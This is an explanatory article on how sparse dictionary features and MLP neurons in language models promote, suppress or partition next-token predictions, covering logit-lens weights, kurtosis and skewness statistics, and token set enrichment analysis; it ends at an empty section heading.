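# Sparse dictionary features that promote or suppress next tokens in the late layers of language models

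## How does a dictionary feature change the prediction of the next token?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In between, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers mean. Single neurons are a poor unit for this work because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

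Researchers train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to split a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Many features have a recognisable trigger, such as text in Arabic script. Others, called output features, are easier to recognise by how they raise or lower the probability that certain tokens come next. Output features are most common in the model's last layers, and their effect on the prediction involves few enough steps to trace by hand.

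### From the residual stream to a probability

Most language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. At each position, the model starts with the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token, and every attention block and MLP adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

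After the last layer comes the final normalisation. As *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes it, this step divides the vector by its scale and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight (some models also subtract the mean). Then comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, its logit. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

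p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over all tokens v.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, "cat", "dog", "the" and a closing bracket, with logits 2, 1, 1 and 0. The table shows their probabilities with these logits, when a feature adds 2 to the logit of "dog", and when a different feature instead subtracts 2 from the logit of "cat".

| Token | Logit | Probability | After +2 on "dog" | After −2 on "cat" |
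|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| dog | 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| the | 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

When a feature raises the logit of "dog", "cat" loses more than half of its probability even though its own logit has not changed, because the probabilities must sum to one. For the same reason, "dog" gains probability when a feature lowers the logit of "cat". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that added 2 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

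Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e², about 7.4. If the feature were twice as active and added 4, the factor would be about 55 and the probability of "dog" would reach 0.93. The change in probability also depends on the starting logit. If "dog" had started at −6, the same +2 would have raised its probability from about 0.0002 to 0.0016, a large proportional gain that would hardly ever change the text the model produces.

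One can also apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream from the middle of the network and read the result as token scores. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-2. In the version used there, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The early layers often gave nonsense, but the middle layers tended to give sensible guesses that later layers corrected. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and then, in later layers, the correct "oregressive".

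### What a dictionary rebuilds

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few active features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two equations:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each feature (called a "latent" in some papers) has a row of W_enc, its encoder direction. The inner product of that row with x, plus a bias, measures how strongly x points in that direction. The activation function σ then sets most of these values to zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes values below a threshold, and TopK zeroes all but the k largest. The result is a, the list of feature activations. The second line is the decoder. Each feature also has a column of W_dec, its decoder direction d. The reconstruction x̂ is a bias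 plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. The training objective penalised reconstruction error and feature activity, but had no term for next-token prediction. As they point out, if a feature nonetheless promotes or suppresses a coherent set of tokens, that is independent evidence that the dictionary captures something the model uses.

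The meaning of a feature depends on which activation x the SAE reconstructs. If x is the residual stream, the features describe a state built up by the embedding and many layers, so a feature need not come from any single layer. A push towards "dog" that layer 15 writes is still present at layer 20 unless something has cancelled it. SAEs at both layers may well have a feature for this push, and counting both features would count the push twice. If x is the output of a single MLP, the features represent parts of what that MLP adds to the residual stream.

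A transcoder also deals with what an MLP writes, but it never sees the answer it has to give. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, keep the encoder and decoder of an SAE (with ReLU as σ), feed in the MLP's input, and train the result TC(x) to match the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The second term penalizes activity, and λ sets its weight. A transcoder feature activates on particular inputs to the MLP and contributes to the MLP's output, which makes it a natural unit for tracing a computation from layer to layer.

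It is less clear whether transcoders or SAEs describe an MLP's output more accurately. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them on a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity to the true vectors 52.6% higher than the SAE's. Ordinary MLPs are not guaranteed to have this sparse structure, so the advantage may not fully carry over to them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that replacing an MLP with a transcoder raised the model's prediction loss more than using an MLP-output SAE of equal sparsity. This is not surprising, because the SAE is given the vector it has to reconstruct, which makes its task easier.

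Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads its input at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer's MLP and for every later one. A single feature can therefore represent an effect that the model spreads over several layers, and its direct effect on the logits comes from the sum of all the vectors it writes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also allows an activation function σ that makes a feature's activation depend on features in other layers.

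### Logit weights

To find out which tokens a feature favours, one treats its decoder direction as if it were a residual stream vector and applies the logit lens to it. With N for the final normalisation and W_U for the unembedding, the feature's logit weights are

w = W_U N(d)

which is one number for every token in the vocabulary. A positive weight means that the feature raises the token's logit, a negative weight that it lowers it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, and Arad and colleagues both use this formula. Bricken and colleagues need an extra matrix in front, because their features live among the MLP's neurons and have to pass through the MLP's output weights before they reach the stream. They also shift each list so that its median is zero, which is harmless because the softmax ignores anything added to all logits alike.

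The formula divides by the scale of d alone, whereas the normalisation in a real forward pass divides by the scale of the whole residual stream vector, of which d is only a small part. Liu and Deng list this among the modelling choices that a reader might fairly question. The error is the same factor for every token, so it changes the size of the weights but not their proportions or the ranking of the tokens. The number of logits a feature adds to a token at a given position is its weight on that token, multiplied by its activation there and by the ratio of d's scale to that of the whole vector. If that ratio were 1, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on "dog" would produce the +2 of the example.

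One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined shows what such a list looks like in practice. It responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Most of its logit weights lie in a large heap around zero. Far to the right sits a much smaller heap, and the tokens in it are Arabic characters and the fragments from which the tokeniser assembles them. (Other features have lists of quite different shapes, and simple statistics can sort them.)

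A list of weights is only a prediction about behaviour, because the feature might be too weak to matter or might be active only where other features have already made Arabic tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore ablated the feature, setting its activation to zero while the model ran, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also steered the model by holding the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a prompt that counted from 1 to 10. The resulting samples were consistent with interpreting the feature as one for Arabic script.

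### Direct and total effect

A one-layer model is a friendly case, because no later layer stands between the MLP and the unembedding. In a deeper model a feature's vector travels along the stream, and every later block takes it in as part of its input and may respond to it. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, give the bookkeeping. Leaving normalisation aside, the change in the logits per unit of a feature's activation is approximately

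W_U [ ∏ (I + J_M)(I + J_A) ] d

where the product runs over all later layers. I is the identity, which stands for the vector passing a block by, and J_A and J_M describe how the output of the attention block and the MLP shifts when their input shifts slightly. Multiplied out, the product becomes a sum over routes, since the vector can go past each block or through it. With n layers still to come there are 2²ⁿ routes: 16 for two layers, more than a million for ten.

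Exactly one route from the feature to the logits bypasses every later block. Its contribution is W_U d, the feature's direct effect, which the logit weights capture. The total effect is the sum over all routes. Ablation and steering measure this total because they change the feature's contribution and then run the rest of the model as usual. Attention can also carry the vector to later positions, so a feature may influence words several tokens ahead while having little effect on the next one.

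A vector written near the end of the network has few later blocks to change it, and one written by the last MLP has none, so in late layers most of the influence should be direct. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-3-1B, where the plain projection matched the results of steering better than their fuller calculation did at layer 22, but several times worse at layer 7.

### Input features, output features and tied embeddings

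Ameisen and colleagues call a feature an input feature if it activates on specific tokens or groups of closely related tokens, and an output feature if it promotes such tokens as the next token. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones. Many features in the middle layers are neither, and these take more work to label.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how an 18-layer model completes a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right initials, which in turn activate an output feature labeled "say DAG".

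Input features have a counterpart to the logit weights. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder direction by the embedding of each token, which shows the tokens that would activate the feature directly. For one transcoder feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

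In some models the two lists are hard to distinguish. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and, transposed, to turn the last vector into logits. Gemma 2 also ties its embeddings this way, while Llama 3.1 uses separate matrices. With tied embeddings, a vector that only records that the current token is "primary" will also score "primary" highly under the logit lens.

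Arad and colleagues show a feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fits this description. It activates on "primary", and its top logit-lens tokens are spellings of "primary". Yet when they steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". In contrast, moderate steering with a layer 22 feature whose top tokens are "hair" and its variants produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The logit weights of the two features look equally coherent, so it took steering to distinguish the feature that represents a word already read from the one that promotes a word to come.

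## Which neurons promote or suppress sets of tokens?

The terms for output features come from earlier work on single MLP neurons. A neuron in GPT-2 has input weights, which determine how active it is at a given position, and output weights, which form a vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The output weights therefore act like a feature's decoder direction, and multiplying them by the unembedding also gives one score per token.

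### Promoting concepts in vocabulary space

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used these scores to work out how MLPs (also called feed-forward layers) build a prediction. Like a feature's logit weights, a neuron's scores give a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and the neuron's activation scales all the scores together.

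To test whether the rankings were meaningful, graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of ten random neurons per layer and noted any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. The top tokens of one neuron in a 12-layer GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those of another included "which", "whose" and "whom". In that model, 37% of the top tokens fitted some pattern, against 16% for random vectors of similar size. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. The patterns appeared at every depth. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns, because they saw the tokens without context and many were fragments of words.

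A token can become the top-ranked prediction because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. Geva and colleagues tested this on 2,000 examples with a 24-layer GPT-2. At each layer, they used the logit lens to find the top token and recorded the scores it received from the ten neurons that contributed most to that layer's output. When the model's final prediction reached the top and stayed there, the highest of these ten scores averaged 8.5 and their mean was 1.3. When a top token was displaced, its highest score averaged 4.0 and the mean was 0.1. That mean should have been clearly negative if neurons had been suppressing the displaced tokens. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLPs work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a token usually drops in rank because others are promoted above it.

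The last two layers of that model did not fit so well, because some of their most influential neurons gave the leading token strongly negative scores. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of neurons (1.7% of the total in GPT-2), including late ones that promote rare tokens. They suggested that these late neurons carry the prediction forward without changing which token leads.

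They also used the rankings to change what a model writes. They picked ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", held their activations at 3, and gave the model prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting text (its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3).

In GPT-2 Large, a single neuron strongly affects whether the model predicts " a" or " an". The correct choice depends on the sound of the next word, which the model has not yet produced. After a sentence about picking a pear, the model continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked" with " an" at a probability of 64%. If "lemon" replaces "apple", the model prefers " a". Researchers ran the lemon prompt while copying in activations from the apple prompt, one neuron at a time. Copying neuron 892 in layer 31 (of 36) restored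 half of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Copying the output of that layer's whole MLP restored 49%, so this neuron accounts for about all of the MLP's contribution to the choice.

The neuron's output weights have a larger inner product with " an" than with any other token. In a sample of about 10 million tokens of text, the model also predicted " an" more often when the neuron was more active. Other neurons generally aren't devoted to a single word. For example, a neuron in layer 28 that at first seemed to be for " though" also promotes " however".

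### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

These results came from individual models, so some of the neurons might have been accidents of a single training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five GPT2-medium models that share an architecture and training data but started from different random weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and looked for its closest match in each of the other models. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation with these matches exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. In the first model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

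They then multiplied the output weights of these neurons by the unembedding and found three common patterns:

| Type | Effect on the logits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | Raises a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression neuron | Lowers a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged | Lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
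| Partition neuron | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not |

In GPT-2's vocabulary, a leading space usually marks the start of a word, so the partition neuron in the table affects whether the model starts a new word or continues the current one. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types. Several neurons often act on the same tokens, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, besides the neuron that promotes years, the model has one that suppresses the same range of numbers.

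Because the types differ in the shape of their score lists, Gurnee and colleagues could look for them among all the neurons in all five models, universal or not. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores, and skew shows whether those scores are mostly positive or mostly negative. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, until a sudden shift at the very end to a much larger number of suppression neurons. This pattern is very similar in all five models, even though they started from different random weights.

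GPT-2's tied embeddings were a possible confounder, because a neuron that only detects a mention of 1970 in the text could look like one that predicts "1970". Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same, so tied embeddings do not explain the depth profile. They could still mislead someone about a particular GPT-2 neuron, especially an early one.

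Gurnee and colleagues compare these neurons to motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract. People usually describe a motor neuron by the muscle it moves, and the researchers argue that a prediction or suppression neuron is likewise better understood as taking an action than as representing something in the text. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a late neuron only adds to a sum of many contributions, and the others may outweigh it.

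They also amended the claim of Geva and colleagues to say that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. The two sets of results conflict less than the claims do, because Geva and colleagues averaged over events from many layers, most of which come before suppression neurons are common, and their data also showed neurons suppressing leading tokens near the end of the model. Late layers are harder to interpret because suppression neurons activate more often when the next token is in the set they suppress, and because a few "entropy neurons" change the model's overall confidence while having almost no direct effect on particular logits.

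### Stages of inference

The depth profile suggests that a model first produces a prediction of the next token and then revises it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) included this idea in a general account of what happens at each depth, in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. When they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the first layer did the most damage, and changes to the middle layers did little.

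Their account has four stages. In detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, the model builds information about meaning and context but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint and turns this information into candidate tokens, with many neurons contributing to each. In residual sharpening, the last layers remove information that is no longer useful and narrow the distribution over next tokens.

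To find where ensembling and sharpening happen, Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in 16 models from five families, using the same kurtosis and skew tests as Gurnee and colleagues. Prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the model's depth, or around layer 20 in a 24-layer model. Suppression neurons then outnumber them. Lad and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each layer and found that the intermediate prediction approaches the final one fastest where prediction neurons become more common.

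The number of such neurons varies between models much more than their position does. In the best of Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2. The families also differ in their training data and much else, so this comparison can't establish that these neurons make a model better.

Lad and colleagues tested the idea of an ensemble by training linear classifiers to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". The classifiers used the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL, first one neuron at a time and then in groups. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. This shows that the neurons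 carry partly independent information about whether the next token ends in "-ing". It is weaker evidence that the model combines them in this way, because the classifiers answered only one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose among about 50,000 tokens.

To study sharpening, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers in the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its final prediction, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Repeating earlier layers had a smaller effect. Models with repeated layers at around 80–90% of their depth also did better on benchmarks. These results are consistent with suppression neurons causing the sharpening, but the experiment can't isolate their effect because repeating a layer also repeats its attention block and its prediction neurons. Prediction neurons could also narrow the distribution by raising a token that already leads.

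Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may belong to several stages. The stages also describe averages over many tokens. For an easy token, the model's prediction may settle much earlier.

### What later work changed

Later studies support the view that output neurons are a regular product of training. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, found that the kurtosis of neurons' token scores rose sharply early in the training of OLMo-2 7B, with the highest values in the middle and final layers. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small models at three points during training. In the last two layers, more than 90% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Removing all the universal neurons, about 5% of the total,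 changed the models' predictions far more than removing all the others. But the largest effect came from the first layer, and Nandan and colleagues did not separate prediction from suppression neurons, so we can learn little about either type from the ablation.

The depth profile also seems to hold in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that prediction and suppression neurons in these models are mostly in the coda, the closing layers that run only once. Ouro is an exception, with these neurons in the repeated block.

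Evidence that such neurons work as coordinated groups is weaker. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) examined neurons that boost or suppress rare tokens in five pretrained models. The activations of the suppressing neurons were consistently but only very slightly more correlated with each other (0.011 to 0.052) than those of random neurons (−0.007 to 0.017).

A more serious problem for the taxonomy comes from the way newer models build their MLPs. In GPT-2 and Pythia a neuron's activation is almost never far below zero, so the neuron pushes the logits in essentially one direction. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream vector x:

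activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function that keeps large positive values and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can have either sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that such a neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. For example, a neuron that promotes years in one text could suppress them in another.

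They also note that reversing the signs of both w_in and the output weights doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, but would turn a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron under the skew test. Five of the 16 models in which Lad and colleagues counted neurons (the Llama and Qwen models) are gated, and for these the split between the two types means little without knowing the usual sign of the activations. A dictionary feature with a ReLU doesn't have this problem because its activation is never negative.

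Gerstner and Schütze instead classify neurons by comparing the direction each one detects with the direction it writes to the residual stream. An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. For example, if the residual stream already points towards "review" as the next token, a depletion neuron for that direction makes "review" less likely. In all 12 models they studied, the typical neuron tends towards enrichment in the early and middle layers and towards depletion in the final layers. From the weights, they hypothesize that depletion neurons carry out residual sharpening, which would explain the shift towards depletion without relying on the sign of the output weights alone.

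The taxonomy also leaves out most neurons, which have no single coherent set of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues try to split these neurons into parts. Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector to maximize the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. They call each resulting vector a vocabulary channel.

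To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that leads the model to put the vector into words. Removing one channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the answers, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more frequent. A single neuron can thus promote several unrelated sets of tokens, and removing one set does not remove the others. The test does not measure how much each set matters when the model processes ordinary text.

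Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small share of neurons were universal, and concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. They proposed repeating their experiments on the features of a sparse dictionary.

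## How can a feature's weights show whether it promotes, suppresses or divides the vocabulary?

A dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of features, and in GPT-2 each has 50,257 logit weights. People who look up a feature usually see only the ten or so tokens at either end of the ranked list, which can mislead them about the rest. Three standard statistics summarise the shape of the whole list and help to separate features that promote a few tokens from those that suppress a few or divide the vocabulary in two.

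### Standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

The standard deviation s measures how widely a feature's weights w spread around their mean μ. For the other two statistics, one expresses each weight as a number of standard deviations from the mean and averages a power of the result over all tokens:

skewness = average of ((w − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((w − μ) / s)⁴

Skewness uses the cube, which keeps the sign of an extreme weight, while kurtosis uses the fourth power, which drops it. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

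The table gives the results for four made-up features in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Tokens that a feature neither raises nor lowers have a weight of 0.

| Effect of the feature | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.10 | 9.85 | 98 |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.10 | −9.85 | 98 |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1 and lowers 500 by 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowers 300 tokens by 1 | 0.46 | −0.87 | 1.76 |

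For the feature that raises 10 of the 1,000 tokens, the mean weight is 0.01 and the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. Each raised token is therefore 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, while the other 990 are 0.1 below it. The raised tokens are 1% of the vocabulary but account for nearly all of the skewness (9.95³ / 100, or about 9.85) and the kurtosis (9.95⁴ / 100, or about 98). When a feature raises half of the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount, every token is one standard deviation from the mean, so the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

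More generally, if a feature moves a fraction p of the tokens by the same amount and leaves the others alone, the kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

The size of the move does not appear in this formula, and it cancels out of the skewness too. These two statistics depend on how much of the vocabulary a feature moves and in which direction, while the standard deviation also depends on how strongly the feature moves it. The usual formula for logit weights gets their overall scale wrong but keeps their proportions, so the error does not affect the kurtosis or skewness. The kurtosis drops below 3, the value for a bell curve, once the feature moves more than about 21% of the tokens.

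In practice, a feature's weights on unrelated tokens are rarely exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues found very similar Arabic-script features in two separately trained models. The features' weights agreed on Arabic tokens but were largely unrelated on all others. The researchers hypothesize that these other weights are interference, meaning that the model would perform better if they were zero but has too many features in too few dimensions to make them so.

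Such noise changes skewness and kurtosis most when a feature affects few tokens. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the feature that raises 10 tokens reduces its skewness to about 3.5 and its kurtosis to about 27. The same noise hardly changes either figure for the feature that lowers 300 tokens.

A search for strongly skewed lists would miss a feature that raised 10 tokens by 1 and lowered 10 others by 1, because its skewness would be 0 even though its kurtosis would be 50. The statistics also don't measure whether the tokens are related, so ten unrelated tokens produce the same numbers as ten names of months.

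### Four groups of features in GPT-2 Small

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, computed these statistics for an SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Most of the lists looked roughly like a bell curve with a few outliers. In feature 6649, a typical example, the highest tokens have to do with statistics and the lowest have no obvious connection. Other lists leaned to one side or had two humps. Bloom and Lin plotted skewness against kurtosis, coloured each feature by its standard deviation, and used the plot to look for counterparts to the neuron types that Gurnee and colleagues had described.

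| Group | Statistics | What the features seem to do |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Low standard deviation, very high kurtosis | Promote one token or a small set, often closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | Promote larger sets, such as digits, words in capitals or one form of a verb |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest |
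| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Lower a set of tokens |

Local context features differ from prediction features mainly in the size of the set of tokens they affect. Bloom and Lin count bracket-closing features as prediction features in their summary.

Feature 4467 is a partition feature, though its top and bottom tokens do not make this obvious. When Bloom and Lin plotted the weights of tokens that begin with a space separately from the others, the two groups formed distinct distributions, with generally higher weights for the tokens that lack a space. The partition features they looked at all seemed to divide the vocabulary by some combination of leading spaces and capital letters, which surprised them.

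They were unsure whether there is a clear boundary between partition and suppression features, and the formulas suggest a reason. In GPT-2, 33,135 tokens (66% of the vocabulary) begin with a space. A feature that evenly raised the other 34% would have a skewness of about 0.67 and a kurtosis of about 1.45. A feature with exactly the opposite effect would have the same kurtosis but a skewness of −0.67, so it would be classed as a suppression feature. Both features divide the vocabulary in the same way. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so lowering 34% of the tokens is equivalent to raising the other 66%. For sets this large, whether a feature "promotes" or "suppresses" tokens is partly a matter of wording.

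Bloom and Lin gave no exact cutoffs for the four groups and did not count the features in each. Good cutoffs may be hard to find, since Liu and Deng tried 23 statistics on the features of larger models and found no natural cutoff in the ones they chose. The several layers after layer 8 can also change the effect of its features. The groups are best treated as a first guess about what each feature does.

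### Testing for a known set of tokens

The shape of a list does not show what its extreme tokens have in common. To find out, Bloom and Lin borrowed a method from biology called gene set enrichment analysis, which biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in, say, patients with a disease. Their version, token set enrichment analysis, works as follows:

1. Choose the sets of tokens to test, such as all tokens made up of digits.
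2. Rank the whole vocabulary by one feature's logit weights, from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the ranking while keeping a running sum. Add to the sum at every token that belongs to the set, and subtract from it at every token that does not.
4. Take the sum's largest distance from zero as the enrichment score.
5. Repeat this for the other sets and features, and inspect the features with unusually high scores.

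Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the set has 10. In the simplest version of the method, each token in the set adds 1/10 to a running sum and every other token subtracts 1/990, so the sum ends at zero. If a feature raises exactly these 10 tokens, they come first in the ranking and the sum reaches 1 after ten steps. If it lowers them, they come last, and the sum falls to −1 before returning to zero over the last ten steps. Now suppose the set is poorly chosen and has 20 tokens, of which the feature raises only 10. If the other 10 are scattered through the ranking, the sum peaks at only about 0.5, even though the feature is the same.

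Bloom and Lin ran the analysis on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness. This choice favours features that promote tokens and leaves out the suppression group. They tested four sets of verbs and five sets of tokens based on spelling, which ranged from 529 punctuation tokens to the 33,135 tokens that begin with a space.

The method can show that a feature is broader than its top tokens suggest. Feature 89 scored highly for the set of all tokens in capitals, and a plot of its weights showed that it promoted many of them. Its top tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, which suggest a narrower feature for two-letter abbreviations. The feature also seemed to improve the model's predictions before words in capitals that did not fit this narrower description.

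Feature 5382, which promotes verbs ending in "-ing", had the highest score for any verb set. The set contained errors because Bloom and Lin used an automatic part-of-speech tagger, which is meant for words in sentences and mislabelled " Viking", "Ring" and "String" as verbs. The feature correctly does not promote these three. In a fully automatic analysis, such errors would simply have lowered the score.

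Overlapping sets caused a different problem. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but most English verbs use the same form for both, so the two scores are largely the same finding. Bloom and Lin did not compare the feature's weights on pairs such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", which would be necessary to tell whether it prefers one of them.

They also tested the 300 most common American boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names. Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, but it is not a feature for names. The tokens it raises include "Mr" and less common male names, its ten lowest tokens are strongly associated with women, and it often activates on punctuation after "he" or "his". It may well suppress words about women as much as it promotes words about men. Its skewness is not negative, however, so a search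 for suppression features would not have found it. It resembles the made-up feature that raises 10 tokens and lowers 10 others.

Feature 18206 had the opposite scores, and its label was roughly right. Many of the tokens it raises, such as " Nicole" and " Louise", are girls' names that did not make the top 300. It often activates on female names already in the text, most strongly on the last piece of a name that the tokeniser has split, such as the "ole" in "Carole", but not on "ole" alone. It seems to recombine the pieces of a name that has already appeared. Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, neither the feature's high logit weights on names nor its enrichment score shows that it helps to predict them.

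The scores also need a comparison with chance. Testing 5,000 features against five sets makes 25,000 tests, so a cutoff that random lists pass 5% of the time would produce about 1,250 false hits. Biologists normally estimate the share of hits that are false, called the false discovery rate. Bloom and Lin skipped this step for lack of time and proposed no threshold for a significant score. Their cases therefore show that the method can find interesting features, but not how often a high score is correct. The method is also limited to sets that someone has thought to list.

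### Suppression features and suppression neurons

The suppression features that Bloom and Lin describe have low kurtosis, which is odd because Gurnee and colleagues identified suppression neurons by their high kurtosis. When Gurnee and colleagues compared suppression with prediction neurons in the last four layers of GPT2-medium, they included only neurons with a kurtosis above 10.

The size of the suppressed sets could explain the difference. In the 1,000-token example, lowering 10 tokens gives a kurtosis of 98, and lowering 300 gives less than 2. If a unit shifts its tokens equally and there is no noise, its kurtosis can exceed 10 only if it moves less than about 8.4% of the vocabulary, or about 4,200 tokens in GPT-2. The examples from Gurnee and colleagues, such as the neuron that suppresses years, are well within this limit. A feature that lowered every token beginning with a capital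 letter would move 33% of the vocabulary, so its kurtosis would be far below 10. It would be a suppression feature only in the loose sense that it lowers the smaller part of the vocabulary.

This would fit Bloom and Lin's guess that their suppression features are really partition features for more specific contexts. But they did not report how many tokens these features lower, so the explanation remains untested. Depth may also matter, because suppression neurons become common only at the very end of a model, and layer 8 of 12 may be too early for features that suppress narrow sets of tokens. The two studies also used slightly different measures. Gurnee and colleagues took the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token's row of the unembedding, which removes differences in row length. Bloom and Lin used the plain dot product, so tokens with long rows can become outliers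 for reasons that have little to do with the feature.

### Are the features just neurons?

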